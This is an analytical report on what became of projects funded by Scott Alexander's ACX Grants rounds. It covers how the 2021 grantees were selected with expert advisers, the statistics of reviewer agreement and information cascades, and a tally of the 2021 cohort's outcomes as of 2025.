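# What became of the projects funded by Astral Codex Ten Grants and other public grant rounds

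## How public grant rounds work and how to read their follow-ups

In a public grant round, the organiser publishes the list of winners and usually the reasons for choosing them. Many such rounds are small. A donor or charity invites applications, picks a few dozen, and gives each winner enough to fund some months of one person's work or buy a piece of equipment. Some organisers later publish a retrospective, an account of what became of the grants. The grantees of one round are called a cohort.

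One such programme is ACX Grants, which the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander runs through his blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX). The blog covers subjects from psychiatry and genetics to AI and politics, according to Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024*. Readers apply with a form that takes 15 to 30 minutes. Volunteers who know the field advise Alexander on the stronger applications, and he makes the final decisions. In his call for the 2025 round on Astral Codex Ten, he asked for "novel ways to change complex systems", whether through technology, new institutions or political campaigns, and expected most grants to be between $5,000 and $50,000. Every few years, winners may get a second short form about their project's progress. Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from their answers.

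Alexander supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Two organisations connected with that movement come up repeatedly in the history of these rounds. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund within EA Funds, makes many small grants for AI safety and related work. Manifund is a charity spun off from Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. It has paid out the ACX grants since 2024 and also runs its own grant programmes.

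Alexander raised $1.5 million for his first round. In Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* (February 2022), he calculated that the same money could have saved about 300 people if given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated could save a life for about $5,000. He thought the round might still do more good, partly because staff at large foundations had told him that they lacked good projects more than they lacked money. They had already funded most of the charities that met their standard and were waiting for people to start new ones. He thought this was most true of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A small round with a short application form can reach people who have never approached a foundation, and a larger funder can take over if the first grant goes well. Alexander hoped that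 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest foundations in the field, would some day give $10 million or so to a charity it had discovered through him.

AI safety funders still run public grant rounds. Manifund's *grantmaking ai* describes a round offering $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for reducing existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Individuals can apply without a legal entity and can use the money to change careers. The AI company Thinking Machines offers safety researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits, according to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). On Lightcone Commons, a new platform, several donors can split the cost of a project, and the organisers have published a report on their first round. Small grants and computing credits suit a field where newcomers may need only a few months'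 pay or some computing time to show what they can do. Other funders use regranting, in which they give named individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion.

### The three ACX rounds

| Cohort | Awards announced | Applications | Grants | Total of the published awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | December 2021 | 656 | 38 | $1.65 million |
| 2024 | February 2024 | 351 | 34 | $1.31 million |
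| 2025 | October 2025 | 654 | 42 | $1.65 million |

Alexander planned to spend $250,000 on the first round, and outside donors then added $1.3 million. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results* lists 38 winners, with awards from $1,000 to $150,000. Alexander sometimes calls this group the 2022 cohort because the money went out in 2022.

The second round grew in the same way. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, he expected to have $320,000 and make 10 to 15 grants. The award list he posted there two months later has 33 entries and totals four times that sum. Manifund's page for the round gives a slightly higher total of $1.36 million. He did not give the number of applications until March 2024, when he wrote in a post there about what would happen to the rejected proposals that he had received 351 and funded 34. Applicants he turned down could try to sell impact certificates,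 which are tradable claims on a project that a later funder may buy if the project turns out well.

The published list for 2025 is also incomplete. Alexander funded 42 of 654 applications but named only 39 projects in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), because some grantees did not want to be named yet. Total funding was probably somewhat above $1.65 million. He expected to open the next round in late 2026 or early 2027.

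Between 6% and 10% of applicants won a grant in each round. Alexander asked the 2021 cohort for updates in the autumn of 2022. In June 2025 he published a second follow-up, which covers the 2021 cohort after about three years and the 2024 cohort after about one.

### Five outcomes

Alexander comments on his grantees individually without classifying them. To compare cohorts, this report labels each project as delivered, changed course, under way, stopped or unknown, based on how the funder described the project when announcing the award. The examples below come from Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*.

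A grant counts as *delivered* if the grantee made or did what the grant was for. The advocacy group 1DaySooner and its partner Rethink Priorities received $17,500 to survey public opinion on human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. The survey took place and the journal PLOS ONE published the paper, so the grant counts as delivered. That classification doesn't depend on whether the paper will make such trials more likely. Alexander assumed that it would, but complained that he had no way to measure the effect.

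*Changed course* means that the grantee dropped the original project and something else notable came of it. A new method for reaching the same goal does not count. Michael Sklar, a statistician, won $100,000 to write software that would help the US drug regulator check the designs of clinical trials. His team made progress but switched to AI safety research after OpenAI released GPT-4.

A project is *under way* if it hasn't finished what it promised but there is some recent sign of work on it. The recent sign is required because a dormant project could otherwise stay in this class forever. For example, Nell Watson's hazard symbol for endocrine disruptors (chemicals that interfere with hormones) was in the balloting stage of a technical standard in 2025, more than three years after the award.

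*Stopped* covers projects that ended without the promised result or a notable substitute. It also covers any project whose grantee returned the money, whatever they did next. Nils Kraus received $40,000 to study how the brain weighs its own predictions, but he found the work harder than he had expected and returned the grant.

The last label, *unknown*, is for grants whose outcome an outsider cannot determine. Some of these grantees never answered and left no public trace. Others answered in confidence, like the team that received $100,000 for a gene-editing project and has kept the details private. An outcome can still be known when a grantee doesn't reply. Alexander failed to get an update from the founders of Valuebase, a land valuation company that grew out of a 2021 grant, but the company's existence and its investors are on public record.

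### How a follow-up can mislead

Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $50,000 each, $1 million in all, and asks two years later what happened. Eight projects have delivered, one has changed course, one is under way and two have stopped. The outcomes of the other eight are unknown.

The funder can report that 8 of 20 grants delivered (40%), which treats the eight grants with unknown outcomes as having failed to deliver. It can also leave those eight out and report 8 of 12 (67%), which assumes that they did as well as the rest. The evidence shows only that the rate is between 40%, if none of the eight delivered, and 80%, if all of them did.

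Missing replies are common enough in the ACX rounds to affect a count of outcomes. In June 2025 Alexander had no update from 14 of the 40 projects he listed on Astral Codex Ten for the first round, including two extra grants paid for by an outside donor, or from 4 of the 33 in the 2024 round. Some of the silence was accidental, since many grantees told him that his request had gone to their spam folders. He also had no update from Morgan Rivers, who received a 2021 grant to work at the research group ALLFED on modelling food supplies after a global disaster. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten explained that Rivers no longer worked there and that the project was mostly finished and had produced a peer-reviewed paper. In other cases silence probably meant that the project was in trouble. Alexander heard nothing from RaDVaC, a group designing open-source vaccines, and found nothing on its website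 from after 2022. A fair count therefore includes the grants with unknown outcomes in the total and gives their number.

The answers that arrive come mostly from the grantees themselves. In 2022 Alexander asked them to rate their progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* reports an average of 6.5. He offered three possible explanations: the applicants had been too pessimistic at the start, they were now exaggerating to look good, or things really had gone better than expected. The last is plausible, because the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund built on a cryptocurrency fortune, had given several grantees much larger grants in the meantime. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right. Some grantees were plainly candid, including Kraus, who gave himself a 1. But many updates also included appeals for money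 or staff, which Alexander passed on to his readers, and people raising money have a reason to sound successful.

Technical claims can also be hard to verify. When a fertility startup sent Alexander a detailed account of its progress in 2025, he noted that the only evaluator he trusted to understand it had recently founded a competitor. Suppose that in the invented round, a stranger could inspect a product, a paper or a public record for five of the eight delivered projects, while the only evidence for the other three is the grantee's word. The confirmed share of the round is then 25%.

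A grant may have contributed little even to a confirmed result, because the project might have succeeded without it. If four of the eight delivered projects would have found the same money elsewhere within a few weeks, the grants made a real difference to the other four, or 20% of the round. Alexander considered the work of Innovate Animal Ag, a group that promotes technology for animal welfare, excellent, but he wondered on Astral Codex Ten whether his $100,000 had mattered less because the group already had money from Open Philanthropy. A small grant can also matter more than its size suggests if it comes before other funding. Legal Impact for Chickens, which sues factory farms, thanked ACX for launching it and raised more than ten times its original grant within a year, though the evidence that the grant made this possible is the group's own account. A comparison with applicants who narrowly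 missed a grant would be better evidence, but Alexander's follow-ups cover only the winners.

Counting projects also treats them as equal, though their value can differ enormously. If one of the eight delivered projects is worth $10 million by some agreed measure and the other seven are worth $100,000 each, the round has produced $10.7 million in value from $1 million in grants. Without the large success, it would have produced $700,000, less than it cost. The round also falls short of its cost if the large project would have gone ahead without the grant, so the assessment of the whole round depends on that one project.

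Manifold is a project of this sort from the ACX rounds. It received $20,000 in 2021 and had raised $2.4 million within a year. Alexander has said he probably cannot take full credit for it. When he estimated the total value of the startups his first two rounds had helped, he warned that much of it came from one outlier.

Some funders plan for this pattern. They make many grants that will probably fail, hoping that a few large successes will make up for the rest. They judge a grant by its expected value, which is the value of a success multiplied by its probability. A $50,000 grant with a 5% chance of producing something worth $2 million has an expected value of $100,000, twice its cost, even though such grants fail 19 times out of 20. Alexander used a version of this argument when he advised people who were unsure about starting a grants programme to go ahead, because the possible gain was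 very large and the possible loss was limited.

A strategy like this is hard to judge from its results. If all 20 grants in the invented round were independent bets of that kind, a good funder would still have about a 36% chance of seeing every one fail (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). A worse funder, whose grants each had a 2.5% chance of the same success and so only broke even on average, would see at least one large success in about 40% of rounds, compared with 64% for the better funder. Whether a single round produces a large success is therefore only weak evidence about the funder's skill.

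Manifold's success persuaded Alexander that backing several teams on one problem was like buying several lottery tickets. He used that reasoning in 2024 to fund a website for conditional pledges, although a similar one already existed. In a footnote on Astral Codex Ten, he added that he hoped he was not "over-updating on one dramatic event".

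## How a blogger and borrowed experts chose the first ACX grantees

In *Apply for an ACX Grant*, Alexander (2021) invited applications on 11 November 2021, with no conditions on applicants' background. By 28 December, when he named the winners on Astral Codex Ten, he had dealt with 656 applications. At an hour each, they would have taken one person more than sixteen working weeks, but everyone had told him to answer applicants within a month or two. The budget was growing at the same time, and some of the outside donors' money came so late that several winners received more than he had promised them.

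In his February 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay about running the round, Alexander described trying to estimate the value of one of the easier proposals, a request for $60,000 to test possible antibiotics in computer simulations. Estimates of annual deaths from resistant infections ranged from 30,000 to 1 million, and he couldn't tell whether the chance of finding a useful drug was 10%, 1% or 0.00001%. Even assuming a new drug would prevent all those deaths, the expected benefit could be anywhere from 0.003 to 100,000 lives a year. Another applicant wanted the same sum to study why only some countries developed equal gender norms, and Alexander had no common measure for the two proposals.

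So he looked for people who knew the fields. Effective altruist organisations lent him specialists in global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future, and he found others for prediction markets and science policy. His biology committee consisted of a former girlfriend who worked in biotechnology, two of her friends, a reader whose comments on biology had impressed him, and a woman he had met at a party. Luckily, one of the friends turned out to be a semi-professional biology grantmaker, and the reader was a graduate student at Harvard. The woman from the party sent detailed criticisms, such as that a little-known laboratory in Kazakhstan had already investigated an applicant's problem.

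The acknowledgements on Astral Codex Ten list five evaluators for biology but only one each for animal welfare, forecasting, scientific progress, global health and politics. Outside biology, then, Alexander often had only one specialist's opinion to rely on. The evaluators all worked for little or no pay. The LTFF took over the applications about AI.

Judging by his published reasons, Alexander relied on advice more for some grants than for others. Michael Todhunter received $40,000 to automate the testing of nutrient mixtures for growing cells. Several of the biologists Alexander consulted doubted that others would use the results but badly wanted them for their own work, which an outsider could hardly have guessed. Alexander was undecided about a $55,000 project to estimate land values in two Pennsylvania counties, but funded it because he trusted Lars Doucet, who had written guest posts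 for his blog. He also gave $90,000 to an Australian political operative whom readers knew from the comment section, though he admitted he had "no idea what to do with him right now".

The round therefore combined amateur and expert selection. In amateur selection, the person choosing the grants is neither a professional grantmaker nor a specialist in the field. In expert selection, experienced grantmakers or specialists choose the grants or advise on the choice. Much of the 2021 cohort was selected because of expert advice, though an amateur picked many of the experts and could overrule all of them.

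Alexander rejected some projects that he didn't think were bad. Sometimes he couldn't find anyone qualified to judge a project, or a reviewer feared that terrorists or dictators might misuse the results. Two excellent proposals were too expensive for him, so he began introducing the applicants to investors. Near the end he dropped the five or six grants he considered least promising, which he had included mainly to feel that he was supporting many causes. He gave their money to a group developing oxfendazole, a drug against parasitic worms, because most evaluators thought it was the best project in the round. The group's $150,000 award became the largest.

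### What the biologists' agreement can show

In the one quantitative test of his advisers that Alexander reported, the five biologists' ratings correlated with one another at r = 0.55, while his own uninformed guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15.

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 if they move in perfect step, 0 if they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 if one falls in perfect step as the other rises. If the ratings follow a bell curve and r is 0.55, a proposal that one biologist puts in the top half has about a 69% chance of being put there by a second biologist. If r is 0.15, the chance is about 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

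Agreement at that level is high for grant reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. These figures are roughly comparable with a correlation between two reviewers, so Alexander's biologists agreed about twice as well as the Norwegian reviewers.

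The mix of applications may be part of the explanation. Reviewers find it easier to agree when some proposals are excellent and others hopeless. At the Foundation Dam, one of four funders Hesselberg and colleagues studied, reviewers' scores for the same application were the closest together, but reliability was the lowest because nearly all the applications received similar scores. Alexander's pool was much more mixed. One applicant wrote at length about everyone who had refused to fund him. Others spent five paragraphs on why depression is bad and a sentence or two on a web app that might help. Experts and laymen alike can reject such proposals, which makes agreement easier. The biologists may also have shared assumptions, since three of them belonged to one circle of friends. Alexander didn't say how many proposals the figure covered or whether the five rated them without consulting one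 another.

If the reviewers did rate the same proposals independently, their average was much more consistent than any one reviewer's rating. A standard formula for combining ratings gives the average of five such reviewers a reliability of about 0.86, above the 0.75 that researchers commonly call good, so a second committee of similar people would have produced much the same ranking. Alexander took the agreement as a sign that he was "picking up something real", and that much is reasonable, because random ratings would hardly correlate.

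Agreement among evaluators doesn't show that the ranking was right, because they can all make the same mistake. Several biology applicants told Alexander that George Church, a famous Harvard geneticist, was advising them, and he was astonished that anyone with such support needed his money. One of his evaluators, who worked for Church, explained that Church has a great many students and finds it hard to say no. Five evaluators who didn't know this might all have given these applicants extra credit, which would have made their ratings correlate better.

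Studies that compare ratings with later results are less encouraging. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an analysis of 6,873 grants from the US heart, lung and blood institute. The reviewers' ranking would have put a grant that led to a paper in the top tenth by citations ahead of one that didn't about 52% of the time. But all of those grants had already passed review, so the figure is weak evidence of how well reviewers weed out poor applications. Specialists don't necessarily agree with each other more than other reviewers do, either. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than average, perhaps because they noticed more points on which informed people can differ.

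The low correlation between Alexander's ratings and the biologists' has the same limit. He evidently didn't see what they saw, but only the outcomes could show whether they had recognized the projects that would succeed. Checking that would also require the individual ratings, which he never published.

Three proposals received the highest possible rating from one evaluator and the lowest from another. Some of these splits were scientific disputes. In others, the evaluators agreed about what the work could do but not about whether anyone should do it. For example, one was excited by new ways of manipulating viruses, while another worried about bioterrorism.

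Some foundations look for overlooked ideas by giving a single reviewer a "golden ticket" to rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. To test this approach, Wang took 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference had rejected and compared several ways of choosing some of them for a second chance. Judged by later citations, choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as drawing lots. Choosing those with the best average score did better, by nearly 8 percentile points. The result favours averaging the biologists' ratings over trusting the most excited one. But conference papers aren't grant proposals, and average citation rank isn't the best measure for a funder who hopes for one enormous success. Averaging also works poorly for warnings about bioterrorism, because one reviewer may correctly spot a danger that four others missed.

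### An investor's question

The biologists had recommended a project whose science they considered sound. Alexander happened to discuss it with a friend called Misha, an angel investor (someone who puts his own money into young companies). He is evidently the Misha Gurevich listed in the acknowledgements as both an evaluator and a donor. Misha asked why the team needed a grant. An incubator (an organisation that funds and trains new companies) had backed them a few years earlier, and it was known for funding its teams well. He reasoned that if they were now asking a blogger for money, the incubator had probably lost faith in them. He had also noticed that an impressive executive in their older reports was missing from the recent ones.

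Alexander hadn't thought of any of this, and the biologists hadn't mentioned it in their report. Investors routinely make such checks, and Alexander recruited Misha to the evaluation team.

A biologist can estimate whether a treatment would work if a competent team developed it, while an investor asks whether this team will stay together, spend the money sensibly and raise more when it runs out. If the science has a 50% chance of working and the team has a 20% chance of getting far enough to find out, the project has a 10% chance of success. A committee that looks only at the science will overrate the project fivefold, even if all its biologists agree.

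The story is weaker evidence that the investor was right. Alexander didn't reveal whether he funded the project or what became of it. Executives leave for many reasons, and an incubator may have a policy of supporting teams only at the start. But the episode does show that a favourable scientific review had left out facts that any funder would want to know. For small grants to individuals, where one person often is the whole project, those facts may matter more than the science. One reader similarly commented that a funder at this scale is backing a person and should ask for proof that the person has already finished something.

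### When funders follow one another

Misha's suspicion also depended on another funder's judgement, since he treated the incubator's absence as evidence. Several of Alexander's experienced reviewers reasoned in the same way. They argued that applicants clever enough to attempt a project must know of a larger grants programme that suited it better, and were probably applying there too, with ACX as a backup. If the larger programme turned them down, that was a strong sign that nobody should fund them, and if it accepted them, they didn't need ACX, so the reviewers advised rejection either way. Alexander wasn't sure that the world worked like this, but he turned down some marginal applications because of this argument.

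Approval from another funder had the opposite effect. Some applicants reported that Patrick Collison, the billionaire co-founder of Stripe, had given them part of their budget and asked them to raise the rest elsewhere. Alexander tried to judge these projects independently, because Collison's condition would otherwise have been pointless, but admitted that Collison's name moved them to the top of the pile. Other applicants asked for any sum he could spare so that they could tell richer donors he supported them. That alarmed him more, because his decisions might influence far more money than he was giving away.

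Economists call the danger an information cascade. People who see what others have decided may sensibly follow them and ignore their own evidence, and later observers then learn nothing new from their decisions. Suppose half of all projects are good and each funder judges a project correctly 70% of the time. The first two funders judge a project good and approve it. The third has doubts, but two favourable judgements outweigh one unfavourable one, so it approves too, as it would have done whatever its own evaluation found. A fourth funder now sees three approvals, which would imply a 93% chance that the project is good if they were independent judgements. Only the first two provide real evidence, so the chance is 84%, and it stays there however many more funders follow.

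Rejections can also start a cascade. If the first two funders mistakenly turn down a good project, others may refuse it for that reason alone, and the reviewers' argument about backup applications would make this problem worse. Alexander's only remedies were to put more work into some grants than they otherwise seemed to need and to publish a long essay explaining that nobody should rely on his judgement.

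Credentials offered a similar shortcut. Alexander had long disapproved of employers who choose a candidate because of a Harvard degree. After a few weeks of comparing projects he didn't understand, he saw the attraction, since a degree was at least some evidence that an applicant knew the subject. When he had neither a credential nor a famous supporter to go by, he used rules of thumb, such as that new social networks won't replace Facebook and that nobody will ever use argument-mapping software.

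### The rule an amateur has to beat

The day before the essay on grants, Alexander published another about experts who follow a rule that is nearly always right. One example is a security guard who assumes that every noise is the wind. He is correct 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it would do equally well. Alexander suggested that the rock for grantmaking would have "FUND PRESTIGIOUS PEOPLE WHO OTHER PRESTIGIOUS PEOPLE LIKE" written on it.

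This rule is a demanding benchmark for amateur selection. Anyone can follow it without reading applications, so a grantmaker who claims special judgement has to find good projects that it would miss. Alexander warned that most attempts to beat such rules fail, and that if every funder avoids the obvious choices in search of hidden ones, the obviously good teams get no funding. In 2025, after two cohorts, he returned to the subject of credentials.

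The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Rock is Strong* that how well a rule like this works depends on who else is using it. His example was an interviewer who hires only experienced people from the best colleges. This can work very well while other employers overlook such candidates. Once everyone wants them, the best ones already have jobs, and many of those still applying are people other employers had reason to let go. Economists call this adverse selection, and it is a particular problem for a small grants round because prestigious applicants usually have richer funders to approach first. The rule may therefore work well for a large foundation but poorly for a blogger with $50,000 to offer, which makes it easier to beat than Alexander feared.

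One reader thought Alexander had sometimes simply obeyed the rock, citing the $60,000 for Alice Evans, an academic writing about gender norms who was already well established and, according to the reader, already had money from the economist Tyler Cowen. Another criticised the whole method, arguing that a committee would produce a list much like those of existing organisations, which have more experience of choosing by committee. This reader thought Alexander's quick personal guesses might have been better, because only his own perspective was impossible to copy.

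That objection changes how to interpret the correlation of 0.15. To beat the consensus, a grantmaker has to disagree with it and be right. Alexander disagreed with the biologists but assumed they were right, which was prudent given that he called his own guesses uninformed. It also meant that the round could hardly test whether an amateur sees what experts overlook in biology.

### Reasons to run a round anyway

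Two of the three advantages that the essay says might justify a small funder are soliciting proposals from people whom foundations don't reach and raising money. Some donors who wouldn't have trusted a large institution trusted Alexander, though he had trouble thinking of many other people donors would trust in this way.

Alexander found the third, being better at evaluating grants, hardest to defend, because large foundations employ clever people who do it full time. He could think of three exceptions. A few funders, such as Cowen and Collison, may have exceptional judgement. Others have values that no big foundation shares. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for instance, ran a small round only for science and mathematics education. And some people know a narrow field unusually well, as Aaronson did from attending one of the mathematics programmes he supported. Alexander claimed this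 sort of knowledge about prediction markets, but conceded that many of the few people who knew more worked for Open Philanthropy.

A commenter objected to his calling these comparative advantages. A person has a comparative advantage in the task at which they are least bad relative to others, and they can gain by specialising in it even if others do everything better. That reasoning applies to things like working hours, which people can't hand over to someone more skilled, but a donor can hand over money. If a foundation would choose even slightly better education projects than Aaronson, he should give it his budget, however much worse he would be at choosing health projects. The objection seems right about evaluation but is weaker against the other two advantages, because a foundation can't take over a blogger's readership or his donors' trust. Someone with only those advantages could collect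 the applications and the money and let others choose, as Alexander did with the AI proposals.

Readers also proposed a lottery, in which a funder would mark every application it would be happy to support and then draw the winners at random. This saves work and spares the losers any stigma. Wang reports that New Zealand's Health Research Council already runs one scheme this way. Wang's own figures suggest a drawback, because rejected conference papers picked at random were cited less than those picked by the reviewers' average scores. But Wang drew from all the rejected papers, and the gap would probably be smaller in a lottery among applications that had already passed a check.

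Another reader pointed out that Alexander got his expert advice almost for free. A funder who had to pay specialists at market rates might spend more on advice than the improvement in its choices was worth, and few new funders can borrow evaluators from half a dozen organisations.

Alexander compared every grant with the Against Malaria Foundation's $5,000 per life saved. By that standard, the $60,000 antibiotics project had to be worth 12 lives and the oxfendazole grant 30. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 12,000 people would be enough for the antibiotics project. But his estimates of such chances differed by a factor of a million, so the benchmark doesn't help a funder much in deciding which grants will meet it. It was more useful as a check on his motives. Alexander admitted that he had made some grants because they were cool, made him look good or suited his politics, and that these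 probably didn't meet the benchmark.

Several readers saw a contradiction between his claim that foundations have more money than good projects and his claim that anyone can still save a life for $5,000. The essay offers a partial answer, which is that the shortage of projects is mildest in global development, where there are always more poor people who need money. But this doesn't explain why foundations with money to spare leave the malaria charity short of funds.

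He advised people with none of the three advantages to give to an established charity. He expected the work to be miserable and was already planning to replace himself with a market in which investors would choose the projects.

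## The 2021 ACX grantees after one year and after three

When Alexander asked the 2021 cohort for updates in the autumn of 2022, his list of 40 projects included the two extra grants from an outside donor. One helped Luca De Leo, in Argentina, get started in AI safety research. The other paid a typist for Saharon Shelah, a prolific Israeli mathematician who leaves many of his results handwritten.

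Astral Codex Ten gives the grantees' own ratings for 33 of the projects. A rating of 5 means the project met expectations. Five of the ratings are below 5 and 24 are above it. The 33 ratings average 6.7, close to the average of 6.5 that Alexander published, which also counts some ratings he kept private.

Grantees used the rating scale so loosely that their average rating is weak evidence about the round. James Koppel, who received $40,000 for tutoring software, gave himself a 5 while reporting that his original plan probably wouldn't work. Michael Todhunter gave himself only a 7, though he had already finished the step his grant paid for, a machine that handles liquids automatically. Nell Watson gave herself an 8 after persuading the standards body IEEE to take up her hazard symbol, although the working group hadn't yet met.

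Five grantees rated their projects 9 or 10 out of 10. Four of them had just obtained new funding, in two cases more than ten times what Alexander had given them, so a high rating could reflect successful fundraising as much as successful work.

### Forty projects in June 2025

The table compares Alexander's original announcement of each grant with his second follow-up, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2025, more than three years later. The amounts exclude the two extra grants, whose sizes he didn't give.

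| Outcome | Projects | Money awarded | Which projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 19 | $625,500 | Manifold; Valuebase; Legal Impact for Chickens; Growth Teams; Good Science Project; Australian lobbying; human challenge trial survey; psychology replications; Crowdfight (scientific collaborations); tap-water testing; cell-culture robot; Metaforecast (forecast search engine); forecasting wiki; Seeds of Science; food-disaster modelling; a candidate for professorships; David Bahry's time before a PhD; Luca De Leo; Shelah's typist |
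| Changed course | 4 | $160,000 | Drug-trial software; tutoring software; the political career of "S"; Seattle voting measure |
| Under way | 8 | $398,000 | Oxfendazole; stroke gel; eggs and sperm from ordinary cells; immunosuppressants; gender research; state climate measures; hazard symbol; plastic-eating beetles |
| Stopped | 2 | $140,000 | RaDVaC; precision weighting |
| Unknown | 7 | $325,000 | Antibiotic targets; mobile slaughterhouses; Stanford biosecurity centre; gene editing; psychiatric drug screening; forecasting questions; neutrino thesis |
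| **Total** | **40** | **$1,648,500** | |

Nineteen of the 40 projects (48%) delivered. If all seven projects with unknown outcomes had also delivered, the share would be 65%. Fourteen grantees had sent no update, but there was enough public evidence to classify nine of their projects, leaving five unknown. The other two unknown projects are those whose teams asked Alexander for privacy.

The delivered projects vary greatly in importance. Spencer Greenberg received $40,000 to try out quick replications of new psychology papers. By 2025 his team had repeated eleven studies and confirmed the results of nine. Shelah's typist has helped make more than fifty papers and preprints available. Siddhartha Roy's $25,000 went towards kits that let people test their tap water for dangerous microbes. A journal published the results, but Roy had tried the kits in only two homes and found no meaningful contamination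 in either. The forecasting wiki is barely active.

Many of the labels are debatable. Alice Evans has done research in 14 countries and territories with the help of her $60,000, but the award also mentioned a book. In 2022 she expected to publish it with Princeton, and her 2025 update didn't mention it, so her project counts as under way. The Segura Lab at Duke University also counts as under way, because it has published many papers but has no stroke gel ready for patients. Lucas Kirschman's team raised beetle larvae on plastic for three generations and isolated twenty gut bacteria that can oxidise it, but hasn't shown that the beetles have become better at digesting plastic. The Stanford group had hired three research assistants by 2022, as the award intended, but the outcome of its planned centre is private. A more generous reader could count all four as delivered, for a total of 23.

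A stricter count could remove four others, leaving 15. Seeds of Science has closed, the wiki is nearly dormant, and only one commenter reports that the food modelling succeeded. Valuebase grew out of a promise to model land values in two Pennsylvania counties, which neither follow-up mentions.

Other projects are hard to classify for different reasons. Trevor Klee planned to develop a safer immunosuppressant for people and is now testing drugs in cats, partly to pay for human trials later. I count his project as under way because he is still pursuing the same goal. Yoram Bauman hoped to get climate measures passed or onto the ballot in seven states by 2024. His Utah petition for a carbon tax didn't get enough signatures, and he is preparing another for 2028. Nathan Young had a $5,000 grant to write forecasting questions, but put it aside, with Alexander's approval, when he won much larger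 grants for similar work. I count his outcome as unknown because he sent no update in 2025 on the original grant or the larger ones.

The count also doesn't separate large grants from small ones, which delivered more often. None of the five awards of $100,000 or more had delivered by 2025, although they made up a third of the money. Sklar's team abandoned the drug-trial software for AI safety research, RaDVaC stopped, oxfendazole is still in trials, and the Stanford and gene-editing projects are private. Of the ten grants of $10,000 or less, five delivered. This doesn't show that large grants are a mistake, since Alexander gave the most money to projects that were expensive and slow. But a funder could raise the share of grants that deliver just by funding easier things, like a wiki or a round of job interviews.

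### Whether the first-year ratings predicted anything

| Self-rating in 2022 | Projects | Delivered | Changed course | Under way | Stopped | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 to 8 | 19 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 or below | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No published rating | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The 2022 ratings hardly predicted which projects would deliver. Projects that delivered had an average rating of 6.8, compared with 6.6 for the other rated projects. One of the five projects in the most confident group delivered, a smaller share than in the middle group.

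This is partly because the confident grantees had taken on harder tasks. Sklar gave himself a 10. His team made its method about ten million times more efficient and showed the software to American and European drug regulators, who encouraged the team to offer it first as a supplementary analysis. The team later changed fields, which Alexander could not have predicted from Sklar's 2022 report.

The Oxfendazole Development Group also chose a 10. Its drug had passed early safety tests and next needed Phase II trials, which would test whether it cures infections in people. In June 2025 the group said it was collaborating on three such trials in Peru, against whipworm, liver fluke and a tapeworm infection of the brain. The US National Institutes of Health was paying for the trials, while donors' money had gone into studies of the drug's chemistry and its toxicity in animals.

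The trials have moved slowly since. The whipworm trial was still recruiting its 249 participants in July 2026, according to Decentrialz's *Phase 2 Study Comparing Different Doses of Oxfendazole*, a copy of the official registry entry. Decentrialz's *Oxfendazole in Mild Parenchymal Brain Cysticercosis* listed the brain trial as not yet recruiting in early 2026, although the group had described it as taking place. DNDi, a non-profit that develops drugs for neglected diseases, is also working on oxfendazole. It reported in March 2026 that it and its partners were working on several other Phase II trials of the drug, in Africa and India. If oxfendazole is approved, it will be hard to tell how much a $150,000 grant for preparatory studies contributed.

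Jeffrey Hsu gave his startup, Ivy Natal, a 9. It was trying to turn ordinary cells into eggs or sperm (in vitro gametogenesis) and had found ways to activate genes involved in meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. After three years it could increase the activity of such genes up to 800-fold but hadn't yet got a cell through the whole process. Alexander noticed that its website had begun to promote faster breeding of cows. The biosecurity group at Stanford, with a 10, still thought its project had gone well, but only Manifold, with a 9, had clearly delivered.

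Five grantees had rated their first year at 4 or below. Crowdfight, which matches scientists who need help with others who can give it, is running the free service it promised, and the forecasting wiki exists, so both count as delivered. Bauman is still campaigning. Beny Falkovich, who was building a system to screen psychiatric drugs, told Alexander in 2024 that his team had made something exciting and would start a company, but he didn't answer further questions, and Alexander couldn't find the company. Nils Kraus returned his grant money.

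The low ratings look more informative if the aim is to spot large successes. No project in this group has publicly grown into anything much bigger than its founder proposed, while Manifold and oxfendazole attracted a lot of money. But five projects on each side are too few to establish a pattern, and ratings in the middle of the scale don't help. Growth Teams, RaDVaC and Seeds of Science each rated themselves 6, but Growth Teams now works in three African countries and two Indian states, RaDVaC has mostly faded away and Seeds of Science has closed.

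### Four grants that grew

The best-known successes of the round are Manifold, Valuebase, Legal Impact for Chickens and Growth Teams. All four were new when they applied, but Alexander had doubts only about Manifold and Valuebase. His reviewers clearly supported the other two.

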